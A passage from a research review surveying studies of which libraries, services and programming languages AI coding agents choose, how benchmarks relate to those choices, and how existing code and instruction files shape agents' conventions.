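
Claude Code wrote its own solution in 252 of the 2,073 picks from February (12%). It named a tool in the other 88%, although Ong and Vikati summarise the result as "agents build, not buy". Custom code is the most common label overall because it can occur in any category, while GitHub Actions can occur only in CI/CD. Custom code was the leading choice for feature flags (switches that turn parts of an application on or off), with 69%, and for login, with 48%.

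The "custom" label is also broad. For login in the Python project, it typically meant code that handled passwords and login tokens with two outside libraries, passlib and python-jose, instead of an outside login service. By the usual definition of build versus buy, such code is only partly built in-house. Ong and Vikati reviewed 50 of the custom picks and found that about 80% were built from scratch. If the extraction missed no other custom builds, the true share would be nearer 10%.

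Newer models wrote their own code more often. Custom code made up 11% of picks for Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. For caching, which stores results to avoid recomputing them, Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own solution, while Fable 5 did in 57% of cases. Part of the overall rise could come from a change in how picks were extracted. The July report describes all its picks as hand-extracted, but its rates for the three older models exactly match those from Claude's February extraction.

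Ong and Vikati say Fable 5 builds more because it is better at building. Its responses suggest a second reason. In one, the stated reason for writing a login system was that Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". Fable 5 structured the code so that Supabase could replace the login system later. It named a specific product as a future replacement for 53 of its 163 custom builds, and it named Redis for all 16 of its caches.

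If missing accounts and permissions push agents towards custom code, how a user makes the request should matter. Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) supports this. Armature sells "growth services" to developer-tool companies and describes the study as part of its work to influence what coding agents choose. Its staff used coding agents to create 75 realistic repositories in 10 languages, then removed services so that the agent would have to choose replacements. The prompts imitated four kinds of user, from a beginner who only describes a problem to an engineer at a large company who must follow compliance rules.

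A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, played the user. It first asked the agent to study the code and recommend a solution. It then either accepted the top recommendation or told the agent to pick the best option and implement it. Armature introduced this step because agents told at the outset to implement something without asking questions tended to build everything themselves. Armature says this was because they could not ask for authorisation to use an outside service.

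In one of Armature's prompts, the user asks for every invoice to be emailed to the customer. An email service usually requires an account and a secret key, and sometimes payment, none of which the agent can supply. If the agent can't ask the user, it can still finish the job with its own code. If it first recommends a service and the user agrees, it can write the code that connects to that service and leave a placeholder for the key.

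Asking first also changed which outside services the agent chose. Armature says market leaders and products built into the large cloud platforms became less dominant. In file storage tests where the agent had always used Amazon S3, it began to choose Cloudflare R2 in some sessions. Armature noticed these effects while designing the study, so they are weaker evidence than a planned comparison of the two kinds of request.

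An agent may not have a single default choice. Someone who types "build an invoicing app" and leaves the agent to work is likely to get more custom code than someone who asks for advice first, even if neither names a technology. Armature's results apply to the user who asks first. They also can't show much difference between what agents recommend and what they use, because the simulated user usually approves the recommendation before the agent writes any code.

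Restrictions in the harness can have a similar effect. In Ong's March study, Codex wrote its own system of user roles and permissions for the Next.js project, then reported that its environment had blocked access to npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. An agent that can't download a package has a good reason to write the code itself. A harness can also come with a service. Amplifying found that OpenAI's Dots default to OpenAI's own platform when they build apps.

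### Differences between Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

The March study gave the same 60 prompts to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. It covered 12 categories and five repositories, which used Next.js, FastAPI, React, Go and Ruby on Rails. The two agents had the same top choice in seven categories. In six of those the shared choice was custom code, and the only product they agreed on was Grafana, for collecting logs. They differed in the other five:

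| Category | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript runtime (the program that executes the code) | Node.js, 50% | Bun, 63% |
| Search | Custom code, 31% | PostgreSQL's built-in search, 37% |
| Text messages and push notifications | Custom code, 27% | Twilio, 59% |
| Scheduled tasks | The operating system's cron, 23% | APScheduler and Vercel Cron, 23% each |
| Running code close to users | Cloudflare Workers, 49% | Vercel Edge, 24% |

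Comparing only each agent's most common choice makes some of these differences look larger than they are. Codex picked PostgreSQL's search in 28% of cases, only three percentage points behind its own custom code. The comparison can also hide differences where the top choices match. Both agents most often wrote custom code for feature flags, in about 40% of cases, but Codex picked a product called Statsig in 27% of cases and Claude Code never did. The clearest gap in the table is over Bun, which Codex picked in only 13% of cases. Anthropic owns Bun and OpenAI owns Statsig, though Ong notes that the pick rates can't show why the agents differ.

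In some projects, the existing framework influenced the choice more than the agent did. For user permissions, both agents mostly wrote their own code in four of the five repositories, but in the Rails project each chose Pundit, a Rails library, in at least 73% of cases.

Armature found that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all picked the same tool in 42% of "cells". Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a summary on a software company's blog, interprets a cell as a case in which all three agents received the same task. The agents disagreed, for example, on applications that hold spoken conversations, for which Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi.

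Three agents are less likely to all agree than two are, so the 42% does not necessarily show weaker agreement than the seven in 12 from March. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, another Amplifying study, each pair of the three agents agreed on 59% to 63% of English prompts, but all three agreed on only 47%.

The agents in Armature's study also differed in how often they searched the web. Codex did so in 94% of sessions, Cursor in about two-thirds and Claude Code in about 30%. When the task called for a sandbox service, which runs code in an isolated environment, Claude Code searched in roughly 80% of sessions. Armature attributes the higher rate to sandbox services being a newer kind of product, which the model had learned less about in training.

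When an agent searches the web, its default choice depends partly on what the web contains that day. According to Pinggy, agents regularly chose Postmark over Mailgun, another email service, once they read that Mailgun's free plan kept data for only one day. Mailgun could change that result by editing a web page, without any change to the model. Relying on search might also make Codex's choices less stable over time than Claude Code's, although Armature tested the agents only over a short period.

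Two features of the method limit how far readers can trust the figures. A second instance of Gemini 3.7 Flash used the conversation and code changes to judge which sessions were valid and which tool the agent had chosen. Armature published 5,292 of the 16,893 sessions (31%) as valid and ready for release. The published sessions are not a random sample, because the judge rejected those that ended without a choice and those in which the repository effectively determined the provider. Armature has made its traces public, including the code changes, so others can repeat the judging.

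### The language of the request

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, tested whether an agent's answer depends on the language the user writes in. They put 60 questions to three agents in both English and Simplified Chinese. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and ZCode with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are both based in Beijing. Each agent answered each version of a question twice in each of two to five repositories, for a total of 1,860 responses.

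The prompts named no company, and only one mentioned a region. All requests came from internet addresses in the United States. Companies that mainly serve mainland China received 0.7% to 1.8% of each model's picks when the prompts were in English. When the prompts were in Chinese, these companies received 20% of Claude's picks, 26% of Kimi's and 31% of GLM's.

Models change some answers even when given the same prompt again, so Ong and Vikati compared translated prompts with repeated ones. Claude's top pick changed in 30% of translated pairs and about 21% of repeated runs. Compared with repetition, translation raised the rate of change by 18 percentage points for Kimi and 26 for GLM.

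The models seldom dropped the Western products. They mostly added a second recommendation for users in China, as Kimi and GLM explicitly did in nearly 60% of Chinese-language answers. The shift was largest for text messages and notifications, where Chinese companies received 54% to 56% of the picks. The stated reason was that Google's notification service does not reach Android phones in China. For search software, where no such obstacle came up, Chinese companies received no picks in either language.

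Language therefore worked as a clue about the user's circumstances. Ong and Vikati chose all 12 categories because each had a serious Chinese competitor, so the shift would probably be smaller over a wider range of tools. Their published examples also ask which service to use, so the study mainly measures stated recommendations.

This study's data extraction is the most careful in the Amplifying series. Two people or systems independently labeled a sample of 60 responses without seeing the published labels, and they agreed on the main picks in 59.

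In the English results, GLM's picks matched Kimi's on 62% of prompts and its own earlier picks on only 65%. Much of GLM's disagreement with other models may therefore come from its own inconsistency.

### Do model families have recognisable stacks?

*Nobody asked for it* (Schipper, 2026) reports a small independent test that focused on how a model's consistency compares to its agreement with other models. Schipper, a developer writing on a personal website, gave 23 models three short tasks: a service for storing bookmarks, a command-line tool that converts spreadsheet data from one format to another, and a library for calling an unreliable web service. The models completed 266 runs across five harnesses between late September and early October.

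In these tasks, the model had to make choices that were already fixed in the Amplifying repositories. Every run began in an empty directory, and the model had to choose its own framework, storage and testing tools. The prompt specified TypeScript because the first Gemini run without that instruction produced Python. Schipper removed personal settings and connected services from the environment. When an agent asked a question, it always received the answer "Choose whatever you think is best and build it."

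Schipper identified the choices from the source code, excluding tests and documentation, so a library that a model only recommended would not count. For each kind of choice, Schipper then compared every pair of runs to calculate how often two runs of the same model matched and how often runs of two different models matched.

If runs are independent, the expected rates follow from how often each model uses each option. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of one model's runs that use option *i*, and *q*ᵢ the share for another model. Then

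$$A_{\text{same}} = \sum_i p_i^2 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{different}} = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Suppose one model uses the web framework Express in 80% of runs and Fastify in 20%, while another does the reverse. Two runs of the first model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A run of the first model matches a run of the second with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If both models used Express in 80% of runs and Fastify in 20%, both probabilities would be 0.68. Comparing match rates within and between models distinguishes one model's habit from a default that all models share, which counting the most popular framework would not do.

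Schipper concludes that each model line has a recognisable stack. The models also shared some habits. In 69 of 83 runs of the bookmark task, they added an unrequested field recording when each bookmark was created.

The test is small, with most models making only three or five attempts at each task. All the Claude models ran in Claude Code and all the Gemini models ran in Google's Antigravity, so their stacks could partly reflect those harnesses' instructions rather than the models' own habits. Another harness, Freebuff, ran models from several companies, so differences among them are easier to attribute to the models themselves, although their reasoning settings varied.

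The tasks also need no payments, login or hosting, so Schipper's result only covers frameworks and libraries. The studies by Amplifying and Armature mostly cover services and tools added later.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

Some findings hold across projects and methods. Stripe made up about 90% or more of payment picks in the February study, in the July rerun and, according to Pinggy, in Armature's sessions. In the English and Chinese comparison, each model recommended Stripe in at least 90% of its payment answers in either language, though the Chinese answers often included other services as well. Claude Code almost always chose Vercel to host Next.js projects. Agents also adapted their choices to the existing language and framework, and different agents often gave different answers to the same request.

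The exact shares are another matter, as the figures for custom code show.

| Study | Projects | Who identified the choice | Custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and Vikati, February | Four starter repositories | Claude | 12% |
| Ong, March | Five starter repositories | Manual review | Claude Code 33%, Codex 28% |
| Ong and Vikati, July | The same four as in February | Manual extraction | 21% |
| Armature, September | 51 repositories in the published data | Gemini | Claude Code 19%, Codex and Cursor about 10% |

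In the two studies that include both Claude Code and Codex, Claude Code writes more of its own code than Codex does. Its share of custom code rose from 12% in February to 33% in March, but this does not show that its behavior changed in a month. Both studies tested Opus 4.6, which chose custom code in 14% of its picks in February and 33% in March. The March categories included user permissions, where it wrote its own code in 81% of cases. Ong also counted a choice as custom whenever an agent wrote working code, whatever products the response mentioned.

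Even within the February study, the share of custom code depends on the denominator. The overall figure of 12% is a share of the picks, while the figures for individual models are shares of all responses, including those without an identifiable tool. The figures for individual models are therefore all lower, at 9.5% for Sonnet 4.5, 10.2% for Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Opus 4.6.

The studies also differ in what they count as a technology. PostgreSQL made up 58% of database picks in February, and Neon made up 66% in Armature's study, according to Pinggy. Neon hosts PostgreSQL databases, so an agent that set up PostgreSQL on Neon could be counted under PostgreSQL in one study and Neon in the other. In the July rerun, Fable 5 usually picked PostgreSQL without choosing a host, and Neon was never its main pick. Armature asked for a complete solution and would record the host.

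## Do models that score higher choose different or better technologies?

The studies of coding agents recorded which technologies the agents picked but did not compare those picks with benchmark scores. The connection is probably weak. Some tasks fix the technology, as a bug report in Django does, so the model makes no choice that a score could reflect. Other tasks leave the technology open, but if the tests accept every workable option, the choice doesn't determine whether the model passes.

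Two models can tie in a benchmark ranking without choosing any of the same technologies. Suppose both attempt the same 100 requests for small web applications, and the tests check only what a user can do, such as creating an invoice and downloading it. One model builds everything with Django and PostgreSQL, the other uses Next.js and SQLite, and each passes 70.

In symbols, let *p*ₖ be the share of tasks on which a model uses technology *k*, and *a*ₖ the share of those tasks that it passes. Its overall pass rate is

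$$S = \sum_k p_k a_k$$

If a model passes 70% of tasks with every technology, *S* is 70% whatever it chooses. If its pass rate varies by technology, *S* depends on its choices, but nobody can infer them from *S* alone. A model that scores 73% could pass 73% of tasks in any language, or it could pass 84% in Python and 62% in OCaml and use each half the time.

Programs that pass the same benchmark tests can be written in different languages. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents receive a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The tests compare only behaviour, so agents can use any language. No model in the paper fully solved any of the 200 tasks, but in May Lieret (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved one of them at two different reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python.

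### When the choice does affect the score

A score partly reflects a model's choice of technology if a poor choice makes the solution fail. Suppose ten of the 70 tasks the Next.js model passed also had a test in which hundreds of people save invoices at once. SQLite allows only one write at a time. If that made those ten applications too slow to pass, the model's score would fall to 60.

Programming contests reject programs that run too long. In *CodeElo*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 387 problems from the contest site Codeforces and submitted the solutions to the site. When the prompt named no language, nearly all the models used Python more than 95% of the time. Human contestants mostly use C++, which accounted for 201 of 250 sampled submissions. Quan and colleagues then told several models which language to use, and all of them earned a higher rating in C++ than in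 Python. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) reports the same advantage for C++ on 83 contest problems, where Python programs often ran out of time even when the method was correct.

A model's rank doesn't show which programming language it chose. If every model picks Python, they can all lose points and stay in the same order. The models did better in C++, so the prompt for the CodeElo leaderboard requires it, and the published ranking therefore doesn't reflect language choice at all.

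A model can also lose points because it is less proficient with the technology it picked. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write code with 170 Python libraries and scored the results for correctness, efficiency, maintainability and other qualities. About 11% of the pairs of competing libraries showed a significant difference in quality, and the better library usually varied from model to model. In their main example, GPT-4o's code for converting map data scored 90 out of 100 with the GDAL library and 49 with Shapely. Those scores come from a single pair of programs, but repeated runs of the same prompts gave a gap of at most about 20%. It seems that for most pairs, the choice of library would change a model's score very little.

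Similar averages can hide larger differences on individual tasks. In *Code Generation with Small Language Models* (2025), Phi-4 solved 63.6% of 280 contest problems in Python and 61.1% in C++, with three attempts in each language. But it solved 35 problems only in Python and 28 only in C++. It solved 73.6% in at least one language, so choosing the right language for each problem could raise its score by up to ten percentage points over Python alone. Part of that gain would come from having six attempts instead of three.

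### Two hypotheses and the closest test of them

Benchmark rank could predict technology choice in two ways. Two models' choices might differ more the further apart their scores are, or higher-scoring models might choose technologies that better suit the stated requirements. The first could be true without the second if stronger models choose different technologies that suit the requirements no better.

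No published study appears to have tested either hypothesis directly. ProgramBench comes closest, because Yang and colleagues ran nine models in the same harness, let them choose the programming language and recorded what each one used. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Solutions written in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.2% | 14% |
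| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.4% | 43% |

The two Opus models score highest and use Python least, which seems to support the gap hypothesis, but among the three models in the middle of the ranking, Python use falls along with the score. The remaining four models include the three lowest scorers. Because Python accounts for 36% of all runs, those three can't have averaged more than about 40%, and each of the middle three used Python more than that.

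The size of the score gap between two models is also a poor predictor of how much their use of Python differs. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are 13 points apart in score and 65 points apart in their use of Python, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are 20 points apart in score but only 23 in Python. Over all ten pairs of models in the table, Kendall's τ between the two gaps is about 0.16, a weak association based on five models from three companies.

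ProgramBench can't test the fit hypothesis because its tests don't measure speed or memory use. Yang and colleagues say that solutions that pass can still be "orders of magnitude slower". This could be true of a Python version of lz4, one of the original programs, which is a compression tool designed to be extremely fast.

### What other comparisons suggest

Models of very different ability often choose the same technologies. Ratings on the CodeElo leaderboard ranged from 21 to 1578, yet nearly all the models used Python when they were free to choose. All eight models that Twist and colleagues tested used SQLAlchemy for databases, including one with only 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). This is evidence against the gap hypothesis, at least where one option dominates.

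Models of similar ability can also choose differently. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score within two points of each other on ProgramBench, but GPT-5.4 used Python far more often. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which tests six models on building projects from vague requests, reports that models with similar functional scores differed substantially in design and code size. The leading model also varied by programming language, so a ranking may depend partly on which languages the benchmark includes.

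The evidence is mixed on whether higher-scoring models choose technologies that suit the project better. All eight models that Twist and colleagues tested named Go as the best or second-best language for the high-traffic web server, but only the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, consistently used it. But Llama wrote the other four projects in Python, so its use of Go isn't evidence that it generally chooses better languages.

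Three of the eight models also have CodeElo ratings: 710 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 575 for Qwen 2.5 Coder and 49 for a slightly earlier version of Mistral 7B. Sonnet, the highest rated, made the least suitable choice of the three for the system-level program, which it wrote in Python half the time. But it made the most suitable choice for the trading platform, where the other two relied on Python.

To test the gap hypothesis directly, researchers could give a few dozen models the same open requests many times in one harness and measure how much two models' choices differ with

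$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of runs in which each model uses technology *k*. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models never use the same technology. If one model uses React in 80% of runs and Vue in 20%, and another does the reverse, *d* is 0.6. The gap hypothesis predicts that *d* rises with the difference between the two models' scores on a separate benchmark. Two batches of runs from the same model would show how much of *d* is random variation. The researchers should also check whether the relationship holds among models from one company, since models with the same developer may resemble each other in both scores and habits.

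To test the fit hypothesis, researchers would need requests with requirements that some technologies fail to meet, such as saving 500 invoices at once on a given server. They would first build a competent version with each candidate technology and measure which ones meet the requirements. A model's fit would then be the share of its runs that use one of the technologies that did. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) includes roughly similar tasks, which test whether models can identify a niche framework that suits the job better than a mainstream one. For log analysis, for example, it compares pandas (Python), Spark (Scala), and the scientific language Julia.

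### Do models choose the languages they work best in?

Even if a model's benchmark rank is a poor predictor of the technologies it chooses, the model might still choose those it handles best. Judging this requires knowing how well the same model performs in different languages.

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, 2,000 runs in total. All used the same simple harness and could run the tests themselves. Wu and colleagues counted output tokens, the small units of text a model generates, including its reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the share of problems the model solved at some point in the run, followed by its token use relative to Python on the same problem.

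| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 84% | 82% (0.85×) | 86% (1.07×) | 62% (1.44×) |
| Qwen 3.6 | 84% | 79% (1.21×) | 84% (1.20×) | 77% (1.69×) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 97% (1.34×) | 97% (1.57×) | 99% (1.54×) |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% (1.30×) | 98% (1.36×) | 97% (1.30×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 96% (1.18×) | 96% (1.16×) | 95% (1.28×) |

Programming language had little effect on success, except for Gemma in OCaml. Gemma mostly struggled with OCaml rather than the problems. In the stretches where it made no progress, 92% of its failed versions did not compile.

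Token use varied more. Every model used at least 28% more tokens in OCaml than in Python, and only Gemma's figures for Java and Rust were statistically indistinguishable from its figure for Python. But Python doesn't always use the fewest tokens overall, because a few hard problems can use very many. Counting failed runs, Sonnet used about 6,100 output tokens per solved problem in Python and 4,500 in Rust.

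Wu and colleagues assigned the languages, so their results can't show what the models would have chosen. They do suggest that Python would be a reasonable default for problems like these, since the models solve about as many in Python as in the other languages and usually spend less. The models also used Python while working in other languages. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems, sometimes to try out a complete solution before translating it.

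In CodeElo, by contrast, the models scored lower because they defaulted to Python. The time limits may explain much of the difference. Wu and colleagues allowed ten seconds per test, while CodeElo applied the contest site's own limits. Wu and colleagues' later study also used newer models, let them correct their mistakes, and did not include C++ among its four languages.

On larger programs, too, programming language seems to affect cost more than success. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), Claude Code and Codex wrote 34 chess engines in 17 languages. They produced at least one working engine in every language, but cost and effort rose sharply for the more exotic ones.

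To test the models' language choices, Yang and colleagues repeated ProgramBench but barred the models from using the original program's language. If models always chose the language they worked best in, this rule should have lowered their scores or left them unchanged. Both Opus models scored lower, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other four barely changed. Python's share of solutions rose from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models may not reliably identify which language best suits a task and their own abilities.

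The GPT result is hard to interpret, though. None of the original programs is in Python, so the 79% of GPT-5.4's solutions that were in Python already obeyed the rule. If the improvement is in percentage points and came only from the other 21%, those solutions would have had to gain an average of 20 points each. Some of the improvement may instead come from the changed prompt or random variation between runs. Opus may also have done worse because the rule makes it harder for a model to reproduce source code it remembers from training.

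### Does training produce the preference for Python?

Twist and colleagues suspect that Python-centred benchmarks are part of the reason models favour Python. They note that Python first had the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub should give a more balanced mix of languages than the models produced. They infer that AI companies favour Python when they assemble training data or in later fine-tuning. This is a conjecture, since companies seldom disclose what they train on.

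The amount of Python code in the training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java but only 12 of Rust. If volume alone set the default, models would choose Java about as often as Python, but the models in Twist and colleagues' study used Java on only 2% to 10% of benchmark tasks. Rust accounts for 25% of the solutions on ProgramBench, despite having much less code in The Stack v2. Private training sets may have a different mix, but later stages of training or the tasks themselves probably also matter.

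Yang and colleagues attribute the models' language preferences to training rather than to the tasks, because different models chose different languages for the same task. That is good evidence that the models differ, but their figures show that the task matters too. Go accounts for 20% of all solutions but 70% of solutions to projects originally written in Go. Several of those projects are tools for Go programmers, which makes Go an obvious choice.

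There is better evidence that training data affects ability. *OJBench* (2025) compares two groups of models trained on answers from the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Qwen models trained on a broad set of R1's answers did much better in Python than in C++, while the OlympicCoder models, trained on R1's C++ solutions to contest problems, did slightly better in C++. The researchers set the languages, so the comparison can't show whether training also changed which language the models would choose.

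To test whether training data affects how often a model chooses Python, researchers could train copies of one model on equal amounts of code with different shares of Python, then give each copy the same requests that don't specify a language. If the copies trained on more Python chose it more often, the training data would be a cause.

Testing whether benchmarks influence these choices would take a different experiment. Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing automated tests. Researchers could train two copies of the same model, rewarding one for solving problems in Python and the other for solving the same problems in several languages. If only the first copy became more likely to choose Python for new projects, training on Python tests would be responsible. In that case, a company that trained a model to score higher on a Python benchmark could also strengthen the model's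 preference for Python, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

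## How far do existing code and written instructions override a model's defaults?

A model's defaults may matter less once a project contains code. If an invoicing app already uses a library to produce PDF files, an agent adding a new report could use that library or follow its default. A pattern in a project's code that an agent may copy is called a repository precedent. Developers can also state what they want in an instruction file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness gives to the model at the start of each session.

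### Six choices with two correct answers

*Precedent or Intent?* compares the influence of defaults, precedents and instructions in 5,625 trials. The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. In the main experiments, they extended a small web service for managing projects and tasks, written in Python with Flask. They had to add an endpoint (an address where the service answers one kind of request) that returns the details of a single task.

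The details include the task's ID, which the agent can send as a number (`1`) or as a string, meaning text (`"1"`). The automated tests accept both, so the choice can't affect the pass rate. The researchers set up six such pairs of options and ran the study in three stages, the last with only two of the pairs and two of the agents. For the ID, the stages worked like this:

1. **No precedent.** The researchers deleted all the existing endpoints but kept the database model and the basic structure of the application. No remaining code showed how to send an ID.
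2. **Varied precedent.** They restored six endpoints, each in its own file, and rewrote some or all of them to send IDs as strings. Three of the files dealt with tasks, like the new endpoint, and three dealt with projects.
3. **Explicit guidance.** All six endpoints sent IDs as numbers, and the researchers asked for strings with a written rule, a code example or both.

Each agent attempted each version 15 times, starting from a fresh copy each time. Without precedents, all four agents had the same default in each pair, and they used it in 359 of 360 trials. The defaults were mostly the simplest option, such as sending the ID as the database stores it.

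The agents abandoned these defaults almost completely when the existing code did something else. The last two columns of the table give the number of trials, out of 60, in which they chose the opposite of their default.

| Choice | Default | Opposite | Only the three task files use the opposite | All six files use the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task ID | Number | String | 60 | 60 |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` | 60 | 60 |
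| Response format | Plain object | Object inside a `data` field | 47 | 60 |
| True/false names | `completed` | `is_completed` | 60 | 59 |
| Error handling | Return the error directly | Pass it to a central handler | 60 | 60 |
| Priority labels | Lookup table | Chain of if-statements | 53 | 60 |

When all six files used an option other than the default, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt in this stage told them to follow the existing code's conventions but did not name the option. The result therefore shows that agents can recognise and adopt a convention when asked, but not that they would always do so unprompted.

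### Which existing code do agents copy?

The agents mostly copied code that dealt with the same kind of data as the new endpoint. When the three task files used one option and the three project files used the other, the agents chose the option the researchers labelled "alternative" in 347 of 360 trials (96%) if the task files used it, and in 13 (4%) if the project files did. For the priority labels, the alternative was also the agents' default. In the trials where the task files differed from the default, the agents followed the task files in 340 of 360 (94%).

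In all 45 trials in which Sonnet had to choose an ID format and some project files used strings, it had received the contents of those files. In 22 of these trials, it explicitly discussed the conflict before following the task files, so it had not simply overlooked the other project files. The experiment can't show whether Sonnet followed the task files because they were more closely related to the job or because of their location in the project, since relevance and location always varied together.

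Models adopted the alternative less often when the task files disagreed, 49% of the time when two of the three files used it and 21% when only one did. Which files used it also mattered. GPT-6 Sol never used string IDs when the examples were in the files for creating and updating tasks, but always did when they were in the files for updating and listing tasks. Sonnet adopted the alternative field names in 11 of 15 trials when only the listing file used them, but never when only the other two files did. This might be because listing tasks is the closest match to the new job of retrieving one, but the researchers did not test this. They found no clear effect of file placement on Opus's choice of ID format.

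### Rules and examples

In the third stage, the researchers tested Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol on two of the pairs, the ID and the response format. The written rule named the desired option and stated that it took precedence over existing code, while the code example only showed what the option looked like.

Without guidance, neither agent ever used the desired option. With the written rule, they used it and passed the tests in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 with the code example and all 60 with both. GPT-6 Sol followed the code example in all 30 of its trials, but Sonnet followed it in only eight of 30, all of them for the response format. In a further experiment, the agents succeeded in all 60 trials with the rule in the prompt and in all 60 with it in the instruction file.

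The researchers also ran tests in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. For error handling, all 945 solutions that passed the tests and could be classified followed the nearby code. For the response format, the agents followed it in 355 of 417 trials (85%), but in about half of those trials the nearby code already matched their default. When it did not, they followed it in 148 of 210 trials (70%). Most of the exceptions came from Sonnet, which kept its default in all 30 of its trials in the Go project. Adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of trials that used the non-default format and passed the tests from 0 of 120 to 117.

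All six pairs are coding conventions, so the agents never had to choose between Flask and Django, or between Stripe and their own payment code. A technology already in use might influence agents even more than an existing convention does, since replacing a database takes far more work than renaming a field, but these experiments don't measure that.

### When the instruction file and the code disagree

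Instruction files can go out of date, for example when a team changes how its program reports progress but forgets to update the file. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed on four or five conventions. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice. For each kind of convention, Xu and Wu swapped the old and new options in some projects so that a general preference for one option would not distort the totals.

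The agents' choices matched the outdated file in 90.1% of cases and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two. Codex also changed existing, working code to fit the outdated file in 20 runs, and 17 of those runs ended up failing the tests that the project had started with.

Xu and Wu nearly reversed the result by adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all projects. They told the agents to follow existing code when it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and every run passed the tests.

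Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to how the information reaches the model. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, while the model sees existing code only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that hidden text in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. The reversal fits this explanation, but it would also occur if agents obeyed the most specific written rule. A better test would put the outdated line in an ordinary document that the agent opens with the same tool. If the agent then followed the code, the way the information arrived would be the likely reason.

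Instruction files also affect which tools an agent uses. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on tasks from real Python projects, with and without instruction files. The agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects whose files mention uv are probably already set up for it, so the projects themselves may explain some of the gap. But adding instruction files to the same tasks also increased the use of uv and other project-specific tools.

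The instruction files had no statistically significant effect on the share of tasks solved, though they increased costs by about 20%. A line in such a file can therefore change which tools an agent uses without visibly changing its pass rate.

Compliance in real projects seems less reliable than in these experiments. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to check whether 6,541 changes made by agents in 268 projects matched the projects' instruction files. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. Compliance also doesn't prove that an instruction made a difference, because an agent told to use pytest might have used it anyway.

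### Agents copy conventions but rewrite functions

An agent can match a project's style and still ignore much of its code. When it needs a function, it can write one, add an outside library, or call one the project already contains. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents call existing functions. They gave agents 75 series of five requests, each series in an established Python project. Each request had a reference solution that called functions already in the project, and they checked whether the agent called the same ones.

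The best of the eight combinations of model and harness missed 24.3% of these functions. The agents read 83.6% of the relevant existing functions for the first request but only 35.4% for the fifth. Skipping a function isn't necessarily a mistake, but Ma and colleagues also looked for cases in which the agent then rewrote most of the function's logic. This had happened in 13.8% of the series after the first request and 50.8% by the fifth, while pass rates barely changed.

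This limits how far the results for conventions apply to technology choice. An agent can copy a field's naming style from a nearby file, but to reuse a function it has to find the function and decide that it fits. Following the project's existing choice of library is probably harder than copying a naming style but easier than reusing a function, because the library's name appears in import statements and the project's list of required packages.

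### Libraries in real pull requests

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examines which libraries coding agents import in practice. It covers 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Five agents wrote them for 1,832 GitHub projects with more than 100 stars each, in TypeScript or JavaScript (counted together), Python, Go and C#.

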